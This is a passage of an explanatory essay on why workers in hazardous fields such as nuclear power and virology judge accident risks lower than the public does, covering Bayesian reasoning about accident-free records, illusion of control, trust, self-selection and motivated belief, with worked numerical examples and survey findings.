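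The formula for a clean record in a virology laboratory, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of n years without an accident at a plant, if p is the yearly probability of an accident and the years are independent. With a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, a 30-year career has a 97% chance of passing without an accident. Even at 1 in 100, which would be alarming for a reactor, 74% of engineers would retire after 30 years without having seen one.

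Such a record should still change an engineer's mind a little. Suppose she initially thinks the yearly probability of an accident at her plant is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Thirty years without an accident had a 74.0% chance under the higher probability and a 99.7% chance under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, she should now give the higher probability a 74.0 / (74.0 + 99.7), or about 43%, chance of being correct. The table shows the same calculation for other periods.

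| Years without an accident | Chance of this record at 1 in 100 a year | Chance at 1 in 10,000 a year | Updated belief in 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 48% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.7% | 43% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.0% | 27% |
| 300 | 5% | 97.0% | 5% |

Her overall estimate of the chance of an accident in the coming year would fall from about 0.5% to 0.43% over her whole career. If she feels far safer at 60 than she did at 30 only because of her own accident-free record, she has inferred too much from it. Similarly, under the rule of three, which critics applied to the safety record of virology laboratories, 30 years without an accident are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 10%.

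An accident would be much stronger evidence. If one happened in her thirty-first year, she should raise her belief in the higher probability from 43% to about 99%.

Pooling the records of similar plants provides much more evidence. Thirty plants that run for ten years without an accident provide 300 plant-years, which is enough to make the higher probability unlikely. An engineer who relies on her industry's record can therefore justifiably be more confident than one who relies on her own. But this holds only if the plants really are similar and the risk stays roughly constant. Pipes corrode as they age, so a good record from a plant's first ten years may not apply to its fortieth.

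### Decisions from experience

The calculation shows how much a clean record ought to count, and psychologists have also tested how people choose after learning about a rare event from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses doctors and parents to introduce the problem. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. A parent reads that figure, whereas a doctor also remembers her own patients. If she has vaccinated 1,000 children, there is a 93% chance that she has never seen a seizure.

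In one experiment, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and pressed each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per press, before making a single choice for real money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six pairs, students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, and those who read the description chose as if it mattered more.

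The simplest reason is that many participants had hardly seen the rare outcome. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10% probability will not appear in seven presses almost half the time. Averaged over the problems, 78% of participants saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In the example above, all 12 people who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

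Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that sampling error explains almost all of the difference between choices from experience and choices from description. Prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data and found that the theory predicted only 27% of the choices from experience when they used the true probabilities. When they used the frequencies that each person had actually seen, it predicted 69%, about as many as it did for people who had read the descriptions. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, who remembered very accurately how often they had seen each outcome. On this view, people treat an event as rare or impossible because their sample contained few cases or none, not because they neglect rare events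 that they have experienced.

Later evidence suggests that small samples are the main cause but not the only one. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* combined 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices. In about a third of the choices from experience, the person had not seen every possible outcome. But when researchers reduced or removed the sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, choices from experience and from description still differed by an average of 15 percentage points, with results ranging from 4 to 26. Some of the methods used to reduce the error also had side effects.

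Part of the remaining difference could arise because people give more weight to recent outcomes, and a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. In the original experiment, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half 59%. But of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found such an effect, nine found none, and two found that early outcomes counted for more.

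For the most serious technological accidents, it hardly matters whether people have a psychological bias in addition to the sampling problem. The rare outcomes in Hertwig's experiment had probabilities of 2.5% to 20%, so a person who kept pressing would soon see them. An engineer whose plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year will probably never experience one, however good her memory is.

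Unlike these students, practitioners learn from description as well as experience, because they also read incident reports and take safety courses. Most members of the public have only descriptions, often of the worst accidents in history. If the experiments carry over, practitioners could give a rare disaster too little weight and the public could give it too much, which would widen the gap between them. This is speculative, because the experiments measured choices about small sums of money, not beliefs about accidents.

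### Years of service

There is little field evidence that people with long service see less danger than newcomers, as they should if familiarity steadily lowered perceived risk. Among the 33 road workers tested in virtual reality, years of experience had no detectable relationship with how often they checked the machine behind them, though most had worked for less than five years. In their report on the student experiment, Kim and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who regularly did lift-truck work underestimated its risks.

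Industrial radiographers handle radiation sources routinely, but they rated radiation as riskier than British citizens did, so familiarity does not always go with lower perceived risk.

Surveys of long-serving staff could also miss a real effect. Habituation usually happens quickly at first and then levels off. The people on the virtual plank changed within 15 short trials. If most of the change in a real job happens in the first few weeks, a comparison of employees with five and twenty years' service would not detect it. People whom the work frightened or injured may also have left, so these surveys would miss them.

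### Accepting warning signs

An organisation can become used to a danger even if its members remain alert. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber seals in its booster rockets had failed on a cold morning. Hot gas had damaged seals on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers investigated the damage and judged it acceptable. As more flights returned safely with damaged seals, they came to expect the damage and became less concerned about it.

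In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules. Each decision departed only slightly from the previous one, which served as the standard. This differs from habituation because it doesn't require anyone's feelings to fade. An engineer who joined just before the last flight would have inherited the standard without seeing any of the earlier damage.

Hindsight makes the danger of accepting a fault look clearer than it was at the time. Every complicated machine has faults that its designers didn't expect, and most of these faults never cause a disaster. Sometimes the original limit was too strict, and engineers are right to relax it. To find out how dangerous it is in general to accept such faults, researchers would have to count the organisations that did so and had no accident, but these cases are rarely written about.

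Near misses are hard to interpret because each one shows both that a fault occurred and that a safeguard worked. Suppose a plant's designers expect a cooling fault once in 100 years and expect the backup pump to fail one time in ten, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. In the next ten years the plant has three cooling faults, and the backup works every time. Faults have occurred 30 times as often as the designers expected. The three successes are weak evidence about the pump, since a pump that fails one time in ten will work three times in a row 73% of the time. A better estimate of the yearly risk is therefore about 3%. The plant's manager should be much more worried than before, but might instead count this as ten safe years and three successful tests.

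Whether people respond this way may depend on how frightening the event was. The students in the road-sweeping experiment repeated it a week later. Those who had been through the simulated accident now checked 70% of the machine's approaches, up from 38%. The increase for the other students, from 71% to 78%, was not statistically significant. Nobody had been hurt in the simulated accident, so for the students who went through it, it was closer to a near miss than to a real accident.

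Kim and colleagues conclude that the simulated accident reduced the effects of habituation. They may be right, but they did not assign the accident at random. The program selected the least attentive students, who had the most room to improve and might have done somewhat better the second time anyway. The students also could not overlook a machine bearing down on them, whereas an engineer who finds a damaged seal after a safe landing can much more easily record it as a success.

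## Perceived control and trust in those who manage the risk

A reactor operator may think an accident unlikely because she expects to prevent it. If a cooling pump fails, she can start the backup or shut the reactor down, while a resident four kilometres away can do neither. Her lower estimate is a mistake only if she overrates her ability to prevent accidents.

Practitioners who slightly overestimate how well a hazard is controlled can greatly underestimate its risk. Suppose a serious fault occurs at an operator's plant once in 100 years and causes an accident unless the crew corrects it. If crews correct 90% of such faults, the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year. If the operator believes they correct 99%, she will estimate it at 1 in 10,000. Overrating the crews by nine percentage points makes her estimate ten times too low, because the risk depends on the share of faults they miss.

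Some accidents also start with a fault that no crew can correct, such as a hidden flaw in the reactor vessel. If these accidents add a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, the total is 3 in 2,000. An operator who thinks only about the faults she can correct will miss a third of the risk, even if she judges her own skill perfectly.

### Control over chance events

It is hard to show that an operator overrates her control, because nobody knows exactly how much she has. Psychologists avoid this problem by studying games of chance, where players have none. Callisto (2019), in *The Relationship Between Optimism and Perceived Control of Life Events*, describes the classic experiments. In one, people valued a lottery ticket more if they had picked it from a box than if the experimenter had handed it to them. In another, they were more confident about predicting a coin toss when they tossed the coin themselves.

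Psychologists call this the illusion of control. The meta-analysis *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means about 73% of people in the conditions meant to create the illusion feel more control than the average person in the other conditions.

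Choice, familiarity and personal involvement all strengthen the illusion of control, and skilled work involves a lot of all three. But a reactor operator's actions do affect the reactor, so her sense of control may be justified. The lottery experiments show only that people can feel in control without good reason.

### Drivers and passengers

Driving is closer to an operator's job, since skill matters but cannot prevent every accident. In 1993 the psychologist Frank McKenna used driving to separate the illusion of control from general optimism. He asked people how likely they were to have an accident as a driver, with control, and as a passenger, without it. According to Callisto, they thought their risk was considerably lower than other drivers' when they drove, but the same as other passengers' when they didn't. McKenna also compared accidents that a driver can do little about, such as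 a burst tyre, with those a driver can influence, such as an accident on a sharp bend.

If people were optimistic about everything, they would also have expected to be luckier than other passengers. McKenna concluded that people think a misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others (the optimistic bias) only when they have an illusion of control. An alternative explanation is that people know their own intentions better than other people's. A driver knows she plans to slow down for the bend, but not whether the driver behind her will.

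*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) combined 27 independent samples and found a larger optimistic bias among people who perceived more control. The strength of the relationship varied with the participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at high risk, and how researchers measured the bias. *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd) reports that an earlier version of the analysis, with 21 studies, gave a correlation of 0.49. That is a large effect by the standards of psychology, though it leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

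A correlation can't show that feeling in control makes people optimistic, and Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd noted in 2001 that no published experiment had tested whether it does. The nearest experiment measured behaviour rather than optimism. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna showed traffic videos to 96 drivers and told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed other cars, which gaps they would pull into, or when they would overtake.

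If the result for speed also holds in industry, perceived control could make an accident more likely. An operator who is sure she can recover from a fault may run the plant closer to its limits and lose some of the safety her skill provides.

In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, 13 people drove a 180 km route and rated the risk aloud at 13 places. Another 10 rated the same places as passengers, and 14 rated them from videos. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video group gave the highest. The difference between drivers and passengers is the better evidence about control because both groups were on the road, but the groups were very small. The drivers' lower ratings may also have been accurate, since they could slow down whenever a place looked dangerous, while the passengers had to rely on a research assistant they probably didn't know.

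### Whether people who feel in control are wrong

DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, concluded that people are optimistic because they persistently overestimate their control. Accident histories offer a rough check on this. Doğan asked 307 drivers to rate their risk as drivers and as passengers, and found that the illusion of control was related to having had more accidents, especially ones in which the driver played an active part. If drivers who felt in control had more of it, they should have had fewer accidents. But spending more time on the road may make people more confident and also lead to more accidents.

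Most of this research compares people's estimates for themselves with their estimates for others, so it can't show that they underestimate their own risk. In *Overview of Moderators*, Helweg-Larsen describes a survey of 813 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. They thought they were less likely to have a heart attack than similar people were, but they still put their own risk higher than researchers calculated it to be. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd think this optimistic bias generally comes more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own.

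An engineer who says her plant is safer than most could be making the same kind of mistake. She may judge her own plant realistically but underestimate how safe the others are.

### From personal mishaps to disasters

Findings about drivers may not apply to reactor engineers, because a reactor accident could harm thousands of people who had no part in it. A car crash mostly harms the people in the cars, and a driver can avoid many crashes by driving carefully.

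In research on mishaps, perceived control mainly lowers people's estimates of their own risk. It has a weaker and less consistent relationship with their estimates of other people's risk. But surveys of nuclear staff have usually asked about the risk to people in general or the chance of an accident, and staff gave low answers to those questions too. Perceived control could explain these answers only if staff think they can protect everyone. An operator could reasonably think so, because shutting a reactor down safely protects the town as well as the operator, whereas a careful driver does much less to protect other drivers.

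Optimistic bias can disappear or even reverse in a real disaster. *Unrealistic Optimism in the Time of Coronavirus Pandemic* recounts an earlier study in which people who knew a radioactive cloud was above them thought they were more likely than others to fall ill from it. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a study of Californian students near the centre of an earthquake. Three days afterwards, the students were not optimistic about their chances of being badly hurt in a natural disaster, but a second group surveyed three months after the earthquake was optimistic. The people in both studies were potential victims, though, and the engineers who run a plant may react differently.

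People seem to be optimistic about the risk of harming others as well as the risk of being harmed themselves. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people were most optimistic about not infecting others, less optimistic about not catching the virus, and least optimistic about avoiding severe symptoms. This may be because they felt they could keep away from others when ill but could do little about how their bodies would respond.

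However, control may not be the main reason. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports a survey of more than 8,000 people. They were also more optimistic about infection than about severe illness (0.80 against 0.35 standard deviations). They felt far more control over infection than over severe illness, but this explained only a small part of the difference in optimism.

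### Relying on colleagues and institutions

Even a very skilled operator has little personal control over the yearly risk at her plant, because other people run it most of the time. Suppose six crews share the shifts, and her crew makes half as many dangerous mistakes as each of the others. The plant will have only about 8% fewer mistakes than if her crew were no better than the rest. If she thinks an accident is a hundred times less likely than her neighbour does, her own skill can't explain the difference. She must also trust the other crews, the maintenance staff, the designers and the inspectors.

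Here perceived control becomes a form of trust, because the operator and her neighbour both depend on people whose work they cannot fully check. They may differ only in how much they trust those people. On the British offshore platforms, organisational factors such as management's commitment to safety had the largest direct effect on how workers saw risk. Virologists who are confident in their laboratory's safety practice likewise rely on whoever tests the air filters and labels the samples.

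Practitioners may have good grounds for this trust. An engineer knows which colleagues double-check a valve and whether managers listen to complaints, while her neighbour has no way to find out. But she may also trust them because she likes them or because doubting them would make her job unpleasant. Her experience is also mostly of ordinary days, and a team that works well then may cope badly with an emergency it has never faced.

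Trust can also make experts agree more closely than their evidence warrants. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) cites a study in which teams of experts estimated the probability of a failure in a nuclear plant. Their first estimates differed by a factor of up to 50, but converged after the teams saw one another's estimates and analyses. Some teams may have found mistakes in their own work. Others may have deferred to colleagues, in which case the final agreement is weaker evidence about the plant than it appears to be.

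### Whom Swedish experts and the public trusted

Sjöberg's Swedish research on nuclear waste management measured trust among experts and the public. The table gives the percentage of each group that lacked trust in the nuclear industry and in experts who had denounced nuclear power.

| Lacked trust in | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear industry | 57% | 16% |
| Experts who had denounced nuclear power | 45% | 78% |

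The experts trusted the industry much more than the public did but trusted its expert critics much less, so they were not simply more trusting in general. The gap between trust in the industry and trust in its critics was 62 percentage points among the experts and 12 among the public, many of whom trusted neither side. An earlier Swedish study that Sjöberg mentions also found more confidence in dissident experts than in those who worked with the industry or the state. Sjöberg thinks the public suspects that experts know less than they claim and that working for the industry or the government corrupts them.

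These differences are large, but trust only weakly predicted how much risk an individual perceived. Among the Swedish public, the correlation between trust and perceived risk was about 0.2 to 0.3 in absolute value, so trust accounted for between 4% and 9% of the variation.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in trust could explain only part of the gap in perceived risk between experts and the public. If trust follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the shares of 57% and 16% put the average expert about 1.2 standard deviations above the average member of the public in trust. If the whole correlation comes from trust lowering perceived risk, that much extra trust would lower perceived risk by between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. With as much trust as the experts, between 51% and 56% of the Swedish public would have rated the risk of nuclear power above "very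 small", compared with the 65% who did and very few of the experts.

Trust could matter more than the correlation suggests, because a single survey question measures it crudely. A member of the public who says she trusts "the nuclear industry" may have only a vague idea of who works in it, while an expert may be thinking of people she has known for twenty years. Trust in people one knows might affect perceived risk more strongly, but we can't tell from a correlation among the public.

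### Cause and effect

The calculation also assumed that trust lowers perceived risk, but people's view of the risk could instead affect whom they trust. Someone who thinks reactors are dangerous has a reason to distrust a company that calls them safe, and someone who thinks they are safe has a reason to distrust a scientist who calls them dangerous. The experts' answers fit this account well. Their low trust in the critics is hard to explain by experience with how waste managers behave, but easy to explain if people trust those who agree with them.

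Trust probably has some effect of its own on how people judge risk. A resident who can't inspect a waste store has to judge it partly by the people in charge. If she learned that they had falsified an inspection report, she would have good reason to think the store more dangerous. An engineer who had inspected the store herself would have less need to trust them, at least about the parts she had seen.

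Trust and low perceived risk may also have a common cause. In the Finnish nuclear plant, employees who thought an accident more likely tended to be less committed to the organisation. Fear of an accident might have weakened their commitment, but a pay dispute or a bad manager could also have made them think worse of the whole plant, including its safety.

Researchers could test these possibilities, which could both be true, with an experiment. They could tell one group that a waste company had hidden a financial loss, which is evidence about its honesty but not its containers. They could tell another group that the containers corrode faster than expected despite the company's best efforts. If trust affects perceived risk, the first group should come to see the waste as more dangerous. If perceived risk affects trust, the second group should come to trust the company less.

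The Swedish correlations alone don't show whether trust lowers perceived risk, but they are small, so trust is unlikely to be the main cause of differences in perceived risk among the public. Among experts, a common cause of both trust and low perceived risk seems at least as likely as a direct effect of trust. For example, a student's liking for nuclear technology may lead her to trust the industry and see little danger in it years before she applies for a job at a plant.

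## Self-selection and what changes after people are hired

A student who thinks reactors are safe is more likely to apply for a job at a nuclear plant than a classmate who thinks they are dangerous. If many people choose jobs this way, plant staff will judge reactors to be safer than the public does, even if nobody changes their mind at work. Workplace socialisation would produce the same gap by changing the views of people who arrived with ordinary opinions.

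Whether an engineer formed her estimate of a plant's risks before or after she was hired affects how much it should count as evidence. If her estimate fell because of what she learned about the cooling system, it reflects information that the public lacks. If she already had the same estimate at 18, her years at the plant did not produce it, although they may have given her good reasons to keep it.

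### How selection alone can produce the gap

Suppose a survey asks everyone in a country for the yearly chance of a serious accident at a nuclear plant. Many answers would probably differ by factors of ten or more, so it is easier to work with their logarithms to base 10. On this scale, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is −3 and an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is −4. Let the logarithms follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and suppose that only people below a cutoff c are willing to work at a plant. The distance from the mean to the cutoff, in standard deviations, is a = (c − m)/s. The average among the people who enter is then

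m − s · φ(a)/Φ(a)

Here Φ(a) is the share of the population below the cutoff a, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, which equals e^(−a²/2)/√(2π). The formula averages the values below a. Weighting each value by the curve's height and adding them up gives −φ(a), and dividing by Φ(a) gives their mean.

If m is −3 and s is 1, the typical estimate is 1 in 1,000, and about two thirds of people are within a factor of ten of it. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a is −1 and the 16% of people with the lowest estimates enter. φ(−1) is 0.242 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the entrants' average log₁₀ estimate is 1.53 below the population's. Without anyone changing their mind, the entrants' typical estimate is about 1 in 33,000, or 33 times lower than the population's.

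These numbers are illustrative. The size of the gap depends on how many people are willing to enter and how much opinions vary to begin with.

| Share of the population willing to enter | How many times lower the entrants' typical estimate is (s = 1) | The same if opinions vary less (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.5 |
| 16% | 33 | 6 |
| 2.3% | 236 | 15 |

Selection also makes practitioners agree more. When only the people with the lowest 16% of risk estimates enter a field, the standard deviation of the estimates within it falls from 1 to about 0.45. A group that nobody with a high estimate joins will agree closely whatever the true risk is, so the close agreement among the Swedish nuclear experts doesn't show that they were right.

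A strict cutoff is unrealistic, because people also choose jobs for the pay, the town or a love of machinery. Some engineers who worry about reactors may go to work on them to make them safer. If people's risk estimates have a correlation of only 0.3 with their reluctance to take the job, the gap between entrants and the population on the logarithmic scale is 0.3 times what it would be with a strict cutoff. When the least reluctant 16% enter, their typical estimate is about 3 times lower than the population's, instead of 33 times lower. Even if only the least reluctant 1% enter, it is about 6 times lower.

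The Swedish survey suggests that such a weak preference would not be enough to explain the experts' low estimates. About a third of the public gave estimates as low as those of nearly all the experts. The nuclear industry could have found plenty of recruits in that third without changing anyone's mind, but it would have had to hire almost nobody from the other two thirds. Either selection was strong, perhaps because it happened repeatedly at school, at university and when people applied for jobs, or some of the experts lowered their estimates later.

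Employers select too. A manager interviewing two equally qualified engineers may prefer the one who seems comfortable with the technology, particularly if the other says she isn't sure the plant should be running.

### Exit by the worried

Selection continues after hiring if the people who worry most are more likely to leave. Suppose half of 1,000 new employees worry about an accident, and each year 10% of the worried and 5% of the others quit. After ten years, 174 worried employees and 299 others remain, so the share who worry has fallen from 50% to 37%. After twenty years it is 25%. A single survey would show less worry among long-serving staff whether worried employees had quit at a higher rate or the work had gradually made people calmer.

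Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) describe how workers may accept a hazardous job without fully understanding its risks, learn about them by doing it, and quit if their experience is bad enough.

Chikitani (2021), in *Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life*, used Brazilian employment records to compare people who had lost a colleague in a work accident with people whose colleague had died for reasons unrelated to the job. Both groups were grieving and short of a worker, but only the first had learned something about the danger of their own work, since they had the same occupation at the same site as the person who died. Their probability of quitting was 1.29 percentage points higher in the year of the death, an increase of 16% on the usual rate. The increase came mostly from newer employees, and there was none among people with at least three years in the job.

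According to Chikitani, people are unsure how dangerous a job is, so those who accept it tend to be those who underestimate the danger. Experience then corrects their beliefs. A death surprises a newcomer more than a colleague who already has years of evidence about the job. Economists often use pay in dangerous jobs to estimate what a large group of people would together pay to prevent one death among them. For Brazil, Chikitani's estimate was $0.73 million when ignoring workers' initial optimism and $1.10 million when accounting for it.

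The quits could have other causes. A fatal accident might mean that the site had become more dangerous, but Chikitani found no evidence of this in measures such as the number of non-fatal injuries. The long-serving workers may also have minded danger less, because people who minded it more had already left. This possibility is harder to rule out, so Chikitani calls the learning explanation tentative. The records also show only who quit, not what anyone believed.

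If Chikitani is right about learning, experience should make practitioners' risk estimates more accurate, which for many of them means higher. This can happen with falls and machinery accidents, which are common enough for workers to hear about one. But a reactor engineer who underestimated the risk of a meltdown when she took the job will probably never see evidence that she was wrong.

Exit might also explain why the few former nuclear workers in the Korean survey did not see less risk than other residents.

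### Training, colleagues and careers

Several things could lower an employee's estimate of the risk after she is hired. A training course may teach her how many safeguards would have to fail before a reactor released radioactivity. If the course is accurate, her lower estimate may be more accurate too. But the plant chooses what to teach, and it may spend four days on how the safeguards work and an hour on the times similar ones failed.

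People can conform to their colleagues without learning anything new about a risk. A new engineer might ask at lunch whether the backup pumps would survive a flood, and her colleagues might smile and change the subject. She might then stop asking but stay just as worried, or she might decide that people who have worked there for twenty years must have thought of it, and so judge the risk to be lower than she did before.

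Career interest could likewise affect what people say or what they believe. An engineer who hopes for promotion may keep a doubt to herself, in which case an anonymous survey could still detect it. Or she may find reassuring arguments more convincing because her salary depends on the plant. Anonymity would not remove this kind of motivated belief.

These effects may reinforce one another within an organisation. The economist Roland Bénabou has modelled groupthink, in which members of a group share a wishful belief. In his model, dissenters can damage morale that helps everyone work, but an organisation that silences them may not learn about its mistakes.

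Comparing people by employer or social circle, as with the toxicologists and the signers of the virology petitions, cannot easily separate these effects from self-selection.

### Akerlof and Dickens's model

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of motivated belief in hazardous jobs in 1982. It draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) describes as the discomfort a person may feel after making a choice and giving up the alternatives. A worker who took a dangerous job for the higher pay may find the danger unpleasant to think about. Since she can't easily undo the choice, she may come to believe that the job is safer than it is.

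Akerlof and Dickens assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs last once adopted. In the first of their model's two periods, a worker in the hazardous job has no way to protect herself, so believing the job is dangerous only makes her afraid. In the second, safety equipment becomes available, but she buys it only if she still thinks the job is dangerous enough, so having convinced herself that it was safe may leave her unprotected.

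A numerical example shows how she might trade one against the other. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% per period and an accident would cost her $100,000, so her expected loss is $1,000 per period. She would pay another $1,000 per period to be rid of the fear if she believes the true figure, and proportionally less if she believes a lower one. The equipment prevents the accident and removes the fear.

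If the equipment costs $500, she will buy it as long as she thinks the accident risk and the fear together cost her at least that much. The lowest risk she can believe in and still buy it is 0.25%, at which she expects to lose $250 from an accident and $250 from fear. This belief costs her $250 of fear in the first period and $500 for the equipment in the second, or $750 in total. If she believed the job was perfectly safe, she would feel no fear but would not buy the equipment, and the accident risk in the second period would cost her $1,000. She is therefore better off believing the risk is 0.25%, which is a quarter of the true risk but high enough that she still buys the equipment.

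At a price of $800, the lowest belief at which she would buy the equipment is 0.4%. Holding that belief would cause her fear equivalent to $400, so with the equipment her total burden would be $1,200. That is more than the $1,000 risk she bears if she believes there is no danger and goes without the equipment. She therefore convinces herself that the job is safe and declines equipment that was worth buying. If the law required the equipment, she could believe the job was safe and pay $800 instead of bearing a $1,000 risk. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of result to argue that safety laws can benefit the workers whose choices they restrict.

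The model does not require anyone to calculate like this, since a worker might get the same result by skipping the accident reports. But it does imply that fear is unpleasant enough for people to avoid it, and that they can avoid it by believing something false. Workers in the most dangerous ordinary jobs don't seem to avoid fear this way. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% of those in the most injury-prone industries, such as logging and meat-packing. The workers in the injury-prone industries were willing to accept a risk they rated as high, which is a different trait from rating it as low.

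Loggers may have little choice but to believe their work is dangerous, since they see the injuries. An engineer who has never seen a meltdown can hold a comfortable belief about meltdowns without anything contradicting it. She also has little to lose personally if she is wrong, because most of the people an accident would harm live outside the plant. If the model is right, motivated belief should therefore be most common about rare disasters that mainly threaten other people. But the engineer may also have less fear to suppress, because a distant possibility doesn't frighten her every day the way a falling tree frightens a logger.

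In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers know the true risk when they take the job and lower their estimates afterwards. If self-selection explains the low estimates, they should already be low on the first day. Surveys of people who have not yet started work, or have just started, can therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

### Swedish students before they chose a profession

Sjöberg argues that the gap between experts and the public does not prove that knowledge lowers perceived risk. Experts may have chosen their subject partly because of a view of the technology they already held. He and Drottz-Sjöberg looked for signs of this among 380 Swedish students in their final year of high school, who were aged 18 or 19 and had not begun any professional training.

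Students on programmes that led to university science and technology were much less concerned about the risks of nuclear technology than other students were. Views differed more between programmes than between boys and girls, even though studies of radiation risks regularly find a sex difference.

Economics specialists were also among the least concerned. They presumably learned little about reactors at school, so physics lessons cannot fully explain the low ratings. A general outlook that makes some teenagers comfortable with industry, and also attracts them to technology or business, would explain both groups' ratings.

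This is good evidence that part of the gap exists before anyone is hired, but it doesn't show how large that part is. Few of the students can have gone on to work with nuclear power, and Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg did not follow them to find out whether those few had been the least worried. The students had also spent time on their programmes already, and teachers and classmates could have influenced them. Some may have had a parent who was an engineer and who influenced both their choice of subject and their view of reactors.

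Age also complicates the comparison. The teenagers, especially the boys, rated nuclear risks lower than a mostly adult national sample did. A plant that hired 19-year-old men would therefore start with staff less worried than the adult public, even if it attracted no particular type of person. Their estimates might then rise as they grew older, which could hide any calming effect of the job.

### New and experienced nuclear employees in Belgium

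*The differences in perception of radiological risks* (Perko, Adam and Stassen, 2015) includes people who had just joined the nuclear industry, so its evidence comes from closer to the moment of hiring. It uses interviews from a regular Belgian survey to compare four groups: lay people without experience of radiological risks, lay people with some experience, new employees in the nuclear sector, and staff whose work exposed them to radiation. The interviews covered an accident at a nuclear installation and medical X-rays.

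| Group | Which risk the group rated higher |
|---|---|
| Lay people without experience | Nuclear accident |
| Lay people with experience | No significant difference |
| New employees | Medical X-rays |
| Professionally exposed staff | Medical X-rays |

The new employees ranked the two risks in the same order as the experienced staff, which was the opposite of how most lay people ranked them. If it took long service to form the professionals' view, the newcomers should have ranked the risks as the public does. Habituation and the slow influence of colleagues therefore probably don't explain this difference.

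However, many new employees have probably studied radiation at university, and a nuclear employer may well teach them about doses in their first days. A single lesson could be enough to change the order. The survey therefore cannot separate the effects of self-selection from those of education or early training.

The order of the two risks also doesn't show how far apart the groups' ratings were. Suppose all three groups rate X-rays 3 out of 5, but lay people rate an accident 4, new employees 2.5 and experienced staff 1.5. Both groups of employees would rank X-rays above an accident, but two fifths of the gap between lay people and experienced staff on accidents would have appeared after hiring. Alternatively, the newcomers may have belonged to a generation that worried less, and so might already have been as calm as the experienced staff.

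The lay people with experience ranked between the other lay people and the employees, although they belonged to neither employee group, so something other than a nuclear employer's influence must explain at least part of the order. Perko and colleagues conclude that experience with ionising radiation is an important variable and that people with more of it perceive lower risk. An earlier version of the study, the thesis *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (2013), instead emphasises confidence in the authorities. Employees probably have more of both than the public does, so a survey taken at one time gives little basis for deciding which matters more. Low perceived risk could also lead to either one, since people who fear radiation may avoid experience of it.

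### Commitment to the employer

If staff adopt comforting beliefs about risk, or leave when they are worried, their beliefs about accidents should be related to their commitment to their employer. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* found that staff at the Finnish plant who thought an accident more likely were less committed. Committed employees might have adopted the more comfortable belief, as Akerlof and Dickens's model suggests, and worried employees might have started looking for other jobs.

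Neither has to be true. Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen found in *Perceived nuclear risk, organizational commitment, and appraisals of management* (1995) that both perceived nuclear risk and commitment were most closely related to what employees thought of top management. Employees who trusted the top managers and were satisfied with them saw the plant as safer and were more willing to accept the organisation's goals and values.

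This makes management a plausible common cause. An employee who watches managers postpone repairs has reason both to think an accident more likely and to care less about the company. She would then be basing her risk estimate on evidence, and her commitment and her fear would not need to affect each other. But the influence could also run the other way, since someone committed to the company may judge its managers kindly.

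Another Finnish result counts somewhat against the model. Employees' attitudes to risk did not explain differences in their well-being. If believing in the danger were as unpleasant as Akerlof and Dickens suppose, employees who thought an accident more likely should have felt worse. Perhaps the risk of a rare accident doesn't trouble people much in daily life, so they have little to gain from denying it. Alternatively, the employees it troubled most may have already changed their beliefs or left.

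The survey also could not show whether the less committed employees later quit. If they did, the plant would have lost its more worried staff and the average estimate would have fallen.

### How a panel study could separate the explanations

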